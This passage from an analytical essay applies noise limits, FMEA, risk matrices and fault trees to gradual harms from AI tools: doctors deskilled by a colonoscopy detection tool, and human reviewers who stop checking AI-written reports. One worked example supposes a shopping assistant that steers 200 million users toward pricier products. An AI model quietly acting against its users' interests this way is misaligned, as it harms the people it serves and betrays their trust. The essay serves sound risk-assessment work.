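Noise limits rest on a known relation between dose and harm. NIOSH reports that in 1972 it estimated the excess risk of hearing impairment from 40 years of exposure to noise at 80, 85 and 90 dBA. Nobody has a comparable curve for assisted colonoscopy. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) chose the forgetting rate used in the example, 0.02 per week, to reproduce the decline in the Polish clinics. They had only one before-and-after comparison, so they could have found a rate to match a decline of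 any size. They concede that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom".

Their calculation also assumes 12 weeks without practice, although nearly half of the examinations in that period were unassisted. With practice included in the example's equation, the same forgetting rate produces a drop of less than 10% in 12 weeks, not the 21% they were trying to match. The Norwegian results showed no significant decline, which is a reason to doubt that the true forgetting rate is nearly this high.

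There is better evidence that unaided effort matters. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and those who put in more independent effort improved more. The researchers varied the cost of asking, which changed how often people asked, but participants still chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more. A session of logic puzzles is also weak evidence of how fast a doctor with 27 years of practice might forget.

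The unit of exposure is also less stable than a decibel. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models workers who learn partly by stepping in when the AI fails. As the AI becomes more reliable, these workers have fewer chances to learn this way and need to engage more with the task to preserve their skill. An hour with next year's detection tool might therefore erode more skill than an hour with this year's, so a limit set in hours or examinations would need revision with each major update.

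The lack of a natural threshold is a weaker objection, because noise doesn't have one either. According to NIOSH, OSHA initially adopted an existing limit of 90 dBA, while the Army uses 85. NIOSH first recommended 85 dBA in 1972. It expected about 15% of workers exposed at that level to lose hearing over a working life, and could not establish whether the limit was technically feasible. It kept the limit in 1998, when it put the excess risk at 8% under a revised definition of impairment. NIOSH also halves the permitted time for every 3 dBA increase instead of every 5. By its method, the shift that scored 125% would score about 537%.

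So the limit is a choice in both cases. The people who choose a noise limit have some idea how many workers it will leave unprotected, but there is no such estimate behind the 10% in H-1. Park and colleagues propose a tipping point at which AI reaches about 85% of human capability and human skill collapses. But they call it a hypothesis derived from their model, and Caosun and Aral's equation has no comparable tipping point when use is fixed. An analyst who adopts H-1 should record who chose the limit and why, and should not treat 9% as harmless.

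Hearing loss and skill loss also differ in how they recover. Within a shift, the noise dose never falls, even during time in a quiet room. Hearing can recover after a short exposure, but Verlo notes that the loss becomes permanent after repeated long-term exposure. In the example, skill recovers whenever the doctor practises, so a running total of assisted examinations would still indicate a loss after the doctor had regained the skill. H-1 therefore has to refer to the current balance of forgetting and practice.

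Even that balance may be too optimistic. The example assumes that doctors relearn as readily after a large loss of skill as after a small one. But in Park and colleagues' model, people need existing skill to relearn, so someone who has lost almost all of it recovers extremely slowly. In their simulations with highly capable AI, reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided work raised long-run skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31 on a scale where 1 is full skill. A clinic could adopt a rule like that and still be far beyond the limit in H-1.

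An average can also conceal differences between people. The noise rule compares each worker with that worker's own baseline, but H-1, as worded, applies to the service as a whole. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) presents a model in which a population's average skill settles at 1 − (1 − η)x, where x is the share of people who use AI and η is the skill level towards which users drift. If 60% of people use AI and η is 0.7 (both assumed), the average settles at 0.82. An analyst can calculate this without knowing anything about individuals, but the same average could describe a profession in which everyone's skill had fallen by 18%, or one in which 60% of people's skill had fallen by 30% and the rest had lost none. If patients cannot choose their doctor, the analyst should apply the limit to each doctor and report the average separately.

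The most serious difference is that noise never improves a worker's hearing, while the detection tool may help patients whenever it is on. Suppose doctors using the tool find adenomas in 36% of patients, however much their own skill has declined. This figure adds the eight-point gain from the pooled trials to the assumed 28%. A clinic that kept to the 25% cap would eventually find adenomas in 27.9% of its patients, no better than if it had never bought the tool. A clinic that always used the tool would find them in 36%, although its doctors would be far past the limit in H-1. If doctors using the tool find adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, as the Polish clinics did on "on" days, any use of the tool leaves the clinic below 28%.

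Which case applies depends partly on how much assisted work still relies on the doctor's own skill. Caosun and Aral represent this with two terms, one for what the AI contributes regardless of the user and another that grows with the user's expertise. They find that even a fully informed manager may adopt a tool that leaves workers less productive in the long run, because the gains come first, and that a more impatient manager will accept a larger loss. To account for the tool's benefit, the analyst can add a second loss, L-2, for adenomas that doctors miss because the tool was off. The analyst must then check how any cap on use that protects against L-1 affects L-2.

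## FMEA and risk scores when nothing has failed

L-1 and H-1 start from the harm and set a limit on it. An FMEA instead starts from a list of parts or functions, so it includes the doctors' loss of skill only if a row in the table traces an effect to it.

### How an analyst fills in the table

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, summarise FMEA for people who build machine learning systems. In their version, the analyst takes seven steps:

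1. List the functions of the item, or the steps of a process.
2. For each function, identify the failure modes, meaning the ways it can go wrong.
3. Identify the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score its likelihood of occurrence from 1 to 10.
5. Identify the controls that could detect the failure and score detection from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000.
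7. Recommend actions, giving priority to the highest RPNs.

On the detection scale, a 10 means that no test would catch the failure, and a 1 means that detection is almost certain. The scale is easy to misread, and Rismani and colleagues state it backwards.

The table shows three rows for the colonoscopy tool. The occurrence and detection scores are assumed. The severity scores follow the draft car-industry scales presented in VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), which give a 10 to effects on the health of drivers, passengers or pedestrians. The table applies this criterion to patients.

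| Function | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark polyps | No marks appear | Software crash | Doctor misses an adenoma | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Mark polyps | The tool marks fewer polyps than when it was new | The clinic's new cameras produce unfamiliar images | Doctor misses an adenoma | 10 | 4 | 7 | 280 |
| Mark polyps without reducing doctors' unaided skill | Unaided skill falls | Doctors get less practice | Doctor misses an adenoma when the tool is off | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |

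The first two rows are ordinary FMEA. The third has the highest possible RPN, but it exists only because the analyst rewrote the tool's function.

### Wear, degradation and side effects

FMEA can deal with slow processes. Lindsey (2024), in *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment*, a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, gives the example of a bearing that seizes after years of wear. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the classic military text, tells analysts to check every function for "degraded output or operational capability". A detection tool that became slightly less accurate every year would therefore get a row in the FMEA table, even if it never broke down.

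But degradation, like failure, depends on a requirement. The 1980 standard derives failure modes from the "stated requirements", and one of Lindsey's ground rules is that every item can do its intended job "unless failed". An FMEA of the Polish tool would therefore still have no row for deskilling, because the tool worked as specified.

Two features of FMEA seem to offer a way around this. One is that the car industry's current handbook counts "unintended functionality" as a type of failure mode, according to the trade magazine Quality Digest, and eroding a doctor's skill seems to fit that type. But the magazine adds that failure modes concern a product's failure to meet requirements, so a side effect qualifies only if a requirement rules it out. Analysts may also overlook this type. *Here is the offical Ford definition*, a forum post quoting the carmaker's guidance, lists unintended functions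 among the failure modes that teams typically miss.

The other feature is the "Do No Harm" analysis in Lindsey's handbook, which examines whether one system could damage another. It could be applied to the Polish clinics by treating the tool as one system and the doctor as the other. But the analyst still starts from an interaction that is missing, degraded or excessive. The tool's help could count as excessive only after someone has decided how much is too much.

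Thomas (2024) argues in *STPA Introduction* that going through a system function by function does not help analysts find functions that are "unsafe as designed". His example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed even though every component performed as designed. As its legs unfolded during the descent, sensors in the feet picked up the vibration. The computer registered this as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

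Thomas is a co-author of the STPA handbook, and his example is less damaging to FMEA than he implies. "Premature operation" is the first condition on the 1980 standard's checklist, so an analyst who considered engine shutdown as a function could have recorded "shuts down too early". In the deskilling case, the detection tool does not start early, stop late or lose its output, so only the last entry, "other unique failure conditions", fits, and the analyst has to supply the idea.

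### Rewriting the function

Changing "mark polyps" to "mark polyps without reducing doctors' unaided skill" makes a loss of skill a failure, so the team has to say how anyone would detect it. In a clinic that always uses the tool, nobody would, so the detection score is 10. The team then names someone to improve the score by a certain date. If the clinic began to audit examinations done without the tool, the detection score might improve from 10 to 4, reducing the RPN from 1,000 to 400. Scheduled practice without the tool might also reduce the occurrence score.

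But the analyst must already suspect deskilling to write the new function. The row records that suspicion and helps the clinic manage the risk, but the analyst did not find the risk by searching for failure modes. A vaguer wording, such as "mark polyps without causing harm", avoids naming the side effect in advance. Its failure mode is then "causes harm", but the analysis was meant to find out which harms the tool could cause. The list of specific wordings is open-ended, because the tool should also not lengthen examinations, prompt needless removal of harmless tissue or distract the nurse. If the analyst leaves one out, the finished table will not show the gap.

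The new function also needs a numerical limit. If "without reducing" means no reduction at all, the tool fails as soon as a doctor gets slightly worse. If it means a reduction of no more than 10%, the analyst has taken the limit from H-1, which was derived by considering losses and exposure. Even with that limit, the analyst considers only one failure mode at a time under Lindsey's ground rules. A doctor who uses the tool at two hospitals, and exceeds the limit only through combined use at both, would not appear as a failure in either hospital's table.

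FMEA is more useful the second time a problem comes up. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, explains that companies often start from a generic FMEA that contains lessons from earlier products. Once one team has added a row about deskilling to the template, later teams can reuse it for every tool that takes over part of a skilled job. But somebody must first discover the side effect, and a slow loss produces few of the complaints and warranty claims that usually prompt a revision.

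### Small, constant harms under Action Priority

Once the row exists, its scores determine how much attention it gets. A well-known flaw of the RPN is that it can give very different failures the same score. Barsalou compares a failure that could kill somebody (severity 10) but has good detection (2) with one that is barely noticeable (severity 2) but has no detection (10). If both have an occurrence score of 6, both have an RPN of 120.

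In 2019 the American and German car industries' joint handbook introduced a ranking called Action Priority, which, according to VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023), "replaces the risk priority number". The team looks up its severity, occurrence and detection scores in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection, and gets a priority of High, Medium or Low. For High, the team must act or justify the existing controls. For Medium it should do so, and for Low it could act but need not. In Barsalou's example, the dangerous failure is rated High and the barely noticeable one Low.

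*FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a user guide from the software company Relyence, reproduces the full table. The extract below covers failures with an occurrence score of 8 to 10, meaning they happen very often or constantly. Barsalou's version gives the same ratings for these failures. The severity descriptions come from the 2018 draft.

| Severity | Good detection (1–4) | Poor detection (5–10) |
|---|---|---|
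| 1: no discernible effect | Low | Low |
| 2–3: some or many customers find the look, sound or feel unacceptable | Low | Medium |
| 4–6: most customers find it unacceptable, or a convenience function is degraded or lost | Medium | High |
| 7–10: an essential function is degraded or lost, the product breaks regulations, or people are in danger | High | High |

Action Priority never rates a failure with a severity of 3 or less as High, even if it happens all the time and nobody can detect it. Under the old RPN system, a high frequency could partly compensate for low severity. A severity of 3 with 10s for occurrence and detection gives an RPN of 300. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores, and 5,141 had an RPN of at least 100, a threshold he chose for the comparison. Action Priority rated 625 of those as Low. Because the scores were random, the proportion in a real analysis could be quite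 different.

Putting severity first makes sense for a car, where faulty brakes should take priority over a rattle. For a distributed loss, the result then depends on whose experience the analyst scores. The draft scale rates effects "according to what the End User might experience". No patient can notice a six-point change in the chance that a doctor finds an adenoma, which suggests a severity of 1, but the possible effect on the patient's health suggests a 10. If the other two scores are 10, the row is Low with an RPN of 100 at the first severity and High with an RPN of 1,000 at the second.

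The scale does allow for slow harm to health. For manufacturing processes, the draft also gives a 10 to "possible long-term effects on health" of production workers. The number of people affected changes the score only for the mildest complaints, where severities 2 to 4 depend on whether some, many or most customers object.

### Probability in the military risk matrix

MIL-STD-882E, a Department of Defense standard, rates severity and probability but not detection. It defines four levels of severity, based on injury, environmental damage or monetary loss, and combines the severity level with the probability of a mishap to give a risk level.

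| Probability | Catastrophic (death, or $10 million and above) | Critical (permanent partial disability, or $1 million to $10 million) | Marginal (at least one lost work day, or $100,000 to $1 million) | Negligible (no lost work day, or under $100,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
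| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist.

Analysts can judge probability for a single item or for a whole fleet. For a fleet, Frequent means "continuously experienced", so the standard does have a rating for continuous harm. But the rating gives very little information about such harm, because a continuous loss is almost certain to occur whether it is tiny or enormous, so every such loss goes in the top row of the matrix. The matrix also doesn't separate Frequent from Probable, because their rows are identical.

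FMEA has the same problem. On Lindsey's scale, any failure with a probability above 50% gets the top likelihood score. In the car industry's draft, an occurrence score of 10 can mean that a failure is extremely common or that nobody can tell how common it is. The 10 in the third row of the colonoscopy table could mean either.

For a continuous loss, the analyst needs to know how fast the loss builds up and how many people bear it. The matrix has no column for either figure, so both have to go into the severity score, which then depends on how the analyst groups the losses.

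### Fifty cents from 200 million people

Suppose a shopping assistant steers its 200 million users towards slightly more expensive products, costing each of them $0.50 a year. Although nothing has failed, the loss is certain, so the analyst rates its likelihood as Frequent.

| Unit | Loss | Severity | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user for a year | $0.50 | Negligible | Medium |
| A city of 200,000 users for a year | $100,000 | Marginal | Serious |
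| A region of 2 million users for a year | $1 million | Critical | High |
| All users for a day | About $274,000 | Marginal | Serious |
| All users for a year | $100 million | Catastrophic | High |

The assistant does the same thing in every row. If the analyst treats each user's loss as a separate mishap, the risk is Medium, and adding users cannot raise it. Switching from the single-item column to the fleet column doesn't raise it either, because that changes only the probability, which is already at its maximum. If the analyst counts the yearly loss as one mishap, its severity is Catastrophic, and the risk would be High even if the probability were only Occasional.

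The standard defines monetary loss as the sum of the costs "resulting from the projected mishap". This supports using the total if the 200 million losses are a single mishap, but the standard doesn't specify whether they are. It lists costs for repairs, cleanup, injuries and illness, environmental liabilities and fines, none of which clearly includes overpayments by customers.

The choice also affects who must approve the risk, because a High risk needs the user representative's agreement and a Medium one does not. An analyst who wants to avoid seeking that agreement has an incentive to count per user.

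The standard permits tailored definitions if the relevant military department formally approves them, so a program could set the unit in advance, for example as all users over a year. But the dollar thresholds would then be too low for a product of this size. With 200 million users, a loss of five cents each comes to $10 million, which is rated Catastrophic. Almost every flaw would be rated High, and the matrix would no longer help the program decide which to fix first. The program would also have to raise the thresholds and justify the new ones.

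### Alternatives to the matrix

An analyst can avoid the grouping problem by calculating the expected total loss, which is each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed across people and time. For the shopping assistant, the total is $100 million a year whether the analyst adds up users, cities or days. The total also reflects differences that are lost in the matrix. For example, it would fall to $10 million if the loss per user were $0.05.

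Epidemiologists measure harm to health in units of disease burden such as the disability-adjusted life year. Each year of life lost to early death counts as one, and each year lived in poor health counts as a fraction set by the condition's severity. Suppose one in 20 of the roughly 39 extra missed adenomas led to a cancer that shortened the patient's healthy life by ten years. The burden would then be about 20 years, which a clinic could compare with the burden from perforated bowels. Both assumed figures would need evidence. The result also depends on the fractions, which determine how many mild cases equal one severe case, and the measure does not cover losses of money, trust or skill.

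Neither kind of total shows how the loss is spread. The table compares the shopping assistant with a fault that is also certain to cost 100 people $1 million each.

| Way of counting | 200 million people lose $0.50 each | 100 people lose $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix, per person | Medium | High |
| Matrix, everyone together | High | High |
| Expected total | $100 million | $100 million |
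| Individual and societal risk, reported separately | $0.50 per person, $100 million in all | $1 million per person, $100 million in all |

Most people would consider the second case worse, but the two have the same expected total loss. The per-person matrix rates them differently but doesn't show how large the total loss is in the first case. Reporting individual and societal risk separately shows both the difference between the cases and the total loss. An average can still mislead if some users lose far more than others, so the analyst should also report how many people lose more than a stated amount.

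### Whether small harms should add up

Some moral philosophers object to adding up small harms at all. T. M. Scanlon imagines a worker trapped under equipment at a television station, getting painful electric shocks, while a huge audience watches a football match. The station can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon thinks it should do so however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what the worker suffers. By the same reasoning, a company should fix a potentially fatal fault before recovering 50 cents for each of 200 million people, even if the total is more than it would normally spend to prevent one death.

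This is a good reason not to let a single total decide between the two, but the analysis should still include the total. A company can adopt a rule that no number of trivial losses outweighs a death and still need to know that it is costing its users $100 million, because most of its decisions don't involve a death and are usually between the loss to users and the price of a fix.

The objection is also much weaker when each person bears a small chance of something terrible. Suppose a product gives each of 200 million users an extra 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year. The Department of Defense generally treats anything below one in a million as Improbable, so the risk per user is Medium. Across all users, about 20 people would die every year, which is Catastrophic and Frequent, and therefore High. Someone who considers only each person's risk beforehand could still call it trivial,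 but would have to accept the 20 deaths. The missed adenomas, a few of which may become cancers, are more like this case than like the 50 cents.

Small losses can also accumulate on the same people. Derek Parfit, another philosopher, describes a thousand torturers who each press a button that makes the pain of a thousand victims imperceptibly worse. Together, the presses leave every victim in agony. Similarly, if a person used 100 services that each cost them $0.50 a year, they would lose $50 a year, but an analyst who examined one service at a time would rate each loss as Negligible.

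For a loss of money like the shopping assistant's, the analyst can therefore report the loss per person and the total, and treat any risk of death separately. However, these figures no longer produce a single ranking, so managers who adopted RPNs or a risk matrix to decide what to fix first would have to make some of those comparisons themselves.

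## Fault trees for harm made of many small contributions

The FMEA of the detection tool had a row for deskilling only because the analyst had already thought of it. A fault tree starts from the unwanted outcome, so the analyst can put L-1 at the top and look for its causes. The difficulty comes lower in the tree, where the causes may be thousands of small, nearly identical contributions.

### How to build and calculate a fault tree

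NASA recommends choosing a failure as the top event because people agree on failures more easily than on successes. For example, engineers who disagree about whether an aircraft is a success will still agree on whether it has crashed.

The analyst then works downwards one step at a time, asking for the immediate causes of each event, and stops at basic events that need no further explanation. Gates connect the causes to their effects:

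- The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs.
- The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur.
- The output of a k-of-n gate occurs if at least k of its n inputs occur.

Suppose the top event is "the camera image disappears during a colonoscopy". This happens if the camera fails, or if the mains power and the backup battery both fail. The tree has an OR gate at the top, whose inputs are the camera failure and an AND gate that combines the two power failures.

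A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that causes the top event only if all of them occur. The two in this tree are the camera failure alone and the mains and battery failures together. With assumed probabilities per examination of 0.001 for the camera, 0.002 for the mains and 0.05 for the battery, the second cut set has a probability of 0.0001. Analysts usually add the cut sets' probabilities, which gives 0.0011 here. This slightly overstates the risk because both cut sets could occur at once, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are small.

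Birnbaum importance measures how much one basic event matters. It is the probability of the top event if the basic event is certain, minus the probability of the top event if the basic event is impossible.

| Basic event | Top event, if this is certain | Top event, if this is impossible | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera fails | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Mains power fails | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.050 |
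| Battery fails | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The clinic should look at the camera first, since it accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk. According to NASA, risk was similarly concentrated in many past analyses, with fewer than 20% of the basic events contributing more than 90% of the top event's probability. Managers find fault trees useful largely because a few repairs can remove most of the risk.

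### What event chains assume

Thomas lists the assumptions behind fault trees and other methods that explain accidents as chains of failure events. He teaches a rival method, so comparing his list with NASA's own instructions is worthwhile.

| Assumption, according to Thomas | What NASA's handbook says |
|---|---|
| Events are binary | Agrees, and adds that partial failures, such as a half-open valve, are hard to model |
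| Events are deviations from intended behaviour | Agrees in part, but a tree can include normal events, and components that work properly at the wrong time |
| Causes guarantee their effects | Disagrees in part, because one type of gate allows an effect to follow its cause only some of the time |
| Causation runs one way, with no loops | Agrees for standard trees, and tells analysts to cut any loops |
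| The tree leaves out people's reasoning | Agrees in part: analysts include some human errors as events with probabilities, but usually omit inappropriate actions because the possibilities are too open-ended |

The second assumption is less of an obstacle here than in FMEA. An analyst could include "the tool marks polyps as specified" in a tree for L-1 as an event that normally occurs. NASA's "No Miracles Rule" requires analysts to assume that a component keeps working normally if its normal operation helps a fault spread. The assumptions about binary events and loops are harder to avoid, and they cause most of the difficulty in representing chronic losses.

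### When half the reviewers stop checking

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes a loss that could build up from many small contributions. As AI-generated content fills people's work, they and their institutions may lose the ability to detect, contest and correct errors. Suppose an office has 20 reviewers who check reports written by an AI system. Each independently has a 0.5 chance of having stopped checking properly by the end of the year. The office considers its safeguard lost if at least 10 have stopped.

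A 10-of-20 gate represents this exactly, and most fault tree software offers such a gate. Any 10 reviewers form a minimal cut set, so the number of cut sets is the number of ways to choose 10 people from 20:

C(20, 10) = 184,756

The usual shortcut of adding up the cut sets fails here. Each has a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, and together they add up to about 180, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst needs the binomial formula, where p is the chance that any one reviewer stops:

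P(top event) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from k to n

When p is 0.5, all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns of stopping and continuing are equally likely. At least 10 reviewers have stopped in 616,666 of them, so the top event has a probability of 0.588.

To find the importance of one reviewer, suppose first that she has certainly stopped. The top event then occurs if at least 9 of the other 19 have also stopped, which has a probability of 0.676. If she is certainly still checking, at least 10 of the other 19 must have stopped, which has a probability of 0.500. The difference is 0.176. This is also the probability that exactly 9 of the others have stopped, the only case in which she decides the outcome:

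Importance = C(n − 1, k − 1) pᵏ⁻¹ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 92,378 / 524,288 = 0.176

For a large group with p at 0.5 and the threshold at half, this is close to √(2/πn).

| | 10 of 20 | 500,000 of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal cut sets | 184,756 | A number with 301,027 digits |
| Probability of the top event | 0.588 | 0.5004 |
| Importance of each reviewer | 0.176 | 0.0008 |

These results are correct, but they don't show a manager what to fix. All the reviewers are equally important, so none is equivalent to the faulty camera. With a million reviewers, making sure that one of them kept checking would reduce the probability of the top event by only 0.0004.

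In a group that large, a small change in every reviewer's chance of stopping can greatly change the probability of the top event, even though no single reviewer matters much. If each reviewer's chance of stopping fell from 50% to 49.9%, the probability of the top event would fall from about 50% to about 2%, because the number who stop would rarely be more than 1,000 away from its average. Birnbaum importance does not measure this effect because it is calculated by changing one event at a time. NASA also describes sensitivity studies in which analysts change several inputs together, but the analysts first have to suspect that the same thing influences all of those inputs.

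### Losses below the threshold

The top event occurs once 10 of the 20 reviewers stop checking, so the result is the same whether none or nine stop, and whether 10 or all 20 do. L-1 has the same problem. At the Polish clinics' rate of examinations, 78 extra missed adenomas in a year would count as the top event, but 77 would count as success.

One of NASA's examples shows how much loss a failure threshold can leave uncounted. A commuter wants to reach the office by 8:30, but the trip is still marginally successful if he arrives by 9:00. If he arrived at 8:45 on 230 working days a year, he would lose more than 57 hours, and none of those trips would count as a failure.

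As with L-1, the analyst also has to choose a time period. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) points out that a driver who replaces a car every two years needs a different maintenance policy from one who keeps it as long as possible.

An analyst can recover the hidden losses by drawing one tree for each threshold, from "at least 1 reviewer stops" to "at least 20 stop". The 20 top-event probabilities add up to the expected number of reviewers who stop, which is 10. One reviewer's importances across the 20 trees add up to 1, because each reviewer who stops raises the total by one. The same is true for a million reviewers. An importance of 0.0008 therefore means a reviewer is unlikely to determine whether one particular threshold is reached, and is a poor measure of her contribution to the total loss.

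This repair is correct, but the analyst could get the same expected number by multiplying 20 by 0.5. The gates are therefore unnecessary if stakeholders care about the total, as they presumably do with missed adenomas. A single threshold makes more sense where the loss has a tipping point, for example if the office needs at least 11 working reviewers to get through each day's reports.

### Contributions from the same AI model

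The calculation assumed that each reviewer stops checking independently of the others. Leveson and Thomas point out that event-chain methods generally rely on events being independent, except for adjacent ones in the chain. But reviewers who all use the same AI model see the same interface and get the same updates.

Dependence between reviewers can greatly change the probability of the top event. Suppose the top event occurs when at least 600,000 of a million reviewers stop. If each has an independent 0.5 chance of stopping, the top event is effectively impossible, because the threshold is 200 standard deviations above the average. If instead one software update has a 0.5 chance of making everyone stop, and nobody stops otherwise, each reviewer still has a 0.5 chance of stopping, but the probability of the top event rises to 0.5.

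The standard way to handle this in a fault tree is to add a common cause, a single event that makes many components fail together. NASA's handbook gives the example of three redundant components that each fail one time in a thousand. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about one time in 100,000. The handbook's rule of thumb is to include a common cause wherever a system relies on several identical active components. Copies of the same AI model are about as identical as components can be, so an analyst who followed this rule would at least look for a shared cause.

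In the office of 20, the shared cause might be the AI vendor's decision to stop showing sources for the system's statements. Suppose this decision has a probability of 0.5 and would lead at least 10 reviewers to stop checking. Each reviewer also has a 0.3 chance of stopping for unrelated reasons. The top event then has a probability of 0.524.

| Event | Probability | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|
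| The vendor stops showing sources | 0.5 | 0.952 |
| One reviewer stops for unrelated reasons | 0.3 | 0.026 |

The manager now has something worth fixing, because the vendor's decision is about 37 times as important as any one reviewer. But this ranking follows from the assumption that the decision alone would be enough to cause the loss. The analyst could have stated that assumption in one sentence, and would still need evidence about how many reviewers would stop, how quickly, and against what baseline.

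The tree is more useful when there are safeguards to compare. Suppose the office plants errors in some reports each month, and this test has an 80% chance of exposing the decline in time to reverse it. The decision then leads to the loss only if the test also fails, so the two events join at an AND gate and the decision's contribution falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The manager can compare the cost of the test with the cost of making the vendor keep the sources.

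A probability of 0.5 is also an odd way to describe a decision. Leveson and Thomas argue that humans and software do not fail randomly in the way these calculations require. The vendor will know what it has decided, and if it has removed the sources, the top event is certain under the example's assumptions. It is then more useful to estimate how far checking will decline, which a binary top event cannot represent.

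### Why feedback does not fit

A doctor whose unaided skill has slipped may rely more on the detection tool, and so get less practice and lose more skill. In a fault tree, "skill falls below the limit" would have "the doctor uses the tool too often" as a cause, and that event would have "skill falls below the limit" as one of its own causes, so the branch would never end.

NASA tells analysts to cut such loops. If two systems depend on each other, a tree for the first includes only those failures of the second that start within the second. A tree for the doctor's skill would therefore include causes of heavy tool use such as hospital policy, but not the earlier loss of skill. The analysis would omit the feedback that accelerates the decline.

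The analyst could instead divide the year into weeks. Low skill in week 10 could then result from heavy use in week 9, which could result from low skill in week 8. This tree has no loops, but it needs a copy of each event for every week, and NASA warns that dividing events into intervals can greatly increase the number of cut sets. The tree would still have to classify each week's skill as above or below the limit. A fall in the detection rate from 28% to 26% would not register, so in the tree it could not lead to heavier use the following week. STPA does not need the division into weeks, because its diagrams consist of feedback loops.

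### Dynamic fault trees

Dynamic fault trees add gates for when the order of events matters. In a PRIORITY AND gate, which standard trees can also use, the output occurs only if the inputs occur in a set order. NASA's example is a system with a backup unit and a switch to activate it. The system stops when the main unit fails if the switch has already broken, but keeps running if the switch breaks after the backup has taken over.

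An analyst could use this gate for the sudden outage that Catherine Menon worried about. If the tool goes offline before the doctors' skill has worn away, they can cope without it. Suppose the skill takes an average of one year to wear away and an outage occurs after an average of three. If both times follow the exponential distribution that reliability engineers often use, the probability that the skill wears away before the outage is 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The gate improves the analysis of a slow process that ends in a sudden loss, but it doesn't help when the loss itself is gradual.

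Another gate, called a functional dependency, makes one failure trigger others. NASA uses a pair of these gates to model a power system and a cooling system that each need the other, so dynamic trees allow some loops. But in that example the failure of either system immediately disables the other, while in the doctor's case a small loss of skill leads to slightly more use of the tool.

### Fault maintenance trees

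Standard fault trees can account for ageing to some extent, since analysts can update the failure probabilities as equipment gets older. Fault maintenance trees represent wear more directly, as a series of stages that each component passes through before it fails. *Reliability-centered Maintenance of the Electrically Insulated Railway Joint via Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters, Guck and colleagues) presents one for the joints that electrically separate sections of Dutch railway track so that signalling equipment can detect trains. Faulty track geometry, for example, develops into a failure in four stages, over an average of five years. In the model, inspectors visit at fixed intervals and order a repair if the wear has reached a certain stage. The model also uses a new type of gate to represent how the failure of one part speeds up the wear of others.

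Ruijters and colleagues used the tree to compare maintenance policies. About four inspections a year gave the lowest total cost. Lowering the threshold for repairs by a third cut failures by 52% but raised the total cost by 16%. Across 50,000 joints, the model predicted 156 short circuits a year from metal shavings, close to the 150 on record. It also predicted 110 failures from track geometry, but only 48 were recorded. The researchers think engineers under-report the geometry failures. They had tuned some of the model's parameters to the same failure records, so the close matches are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they appear.

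A clinic could use such a tree to model a decline in its doctors' skill. The decline would be divided into stages, the last being the 10% limit in H-1. Audits would serve as inspections, and unaided practice as the repair. The clinic could then compare monthly and yearly audits before choosing one.

However, only the final stage counts as a failure. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (Cauchi, Hoque and colleagues, 2018) defines the method formally and applies it to a heating and ventilation system. In that definition, the tree has one top event and no loops, and an OR gate responds to a component only when it reaches its "failed" stage. The gate that speeds up wear also takes effect only after a complete failure. Earlier stages matter only because they lead to later ones or prompt a repair.

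Patients already bear some of the loss in the earlier stages. The Polish clinics performed about 50 unassisted examinations a week. If their detection rate were 27% for 20 weeks and 26% for another 20, instead of 28% throughout, doctors would miss about 30 extra adenomas. The fault tree would still show no failure, because the rate would never fall to 25.2%, where the final stage begins.

### Whether the extensions represent loss to people

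The railway model includes loss to people only as a "societal cost", which Ruijters and colleagues add whenever track is out of use and set higher for busier lines. This is a reasonable way to represent a distributed loss, because it combines the small delays of many passengers into one figure. But the cost begins only when track goes out of use, so it does not cover a chronic loss.

Other applications focus on the equipment and its costs. *Fault Maintenance Trees* (2017), a talk on the railway work, adds a study of a train's air compressor and counts the costs of maintenance, downtime and failures. *Assessment of Maintenance Policies for Smart Buildings* estimates reliability, availability, the expected number of failures and costs. None of these figures would show that people had spent a winter in slightly cold rooms while the heating wore out.

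The mathematics behind the railway model allows a cost to build up for as long as a component stays in a given state, although the researchers included only the costs of inspections, repairs and track closures. An analyst could use the same method to count half a missed adenoma for every week at 27% and one for every week at 26%, and arrive at the 30 missed adenomas. That total would represent a chronic loss to people. But the calculation needs only the stages and the time spent in each, so it doesn't use the fault tree's gates or top event.

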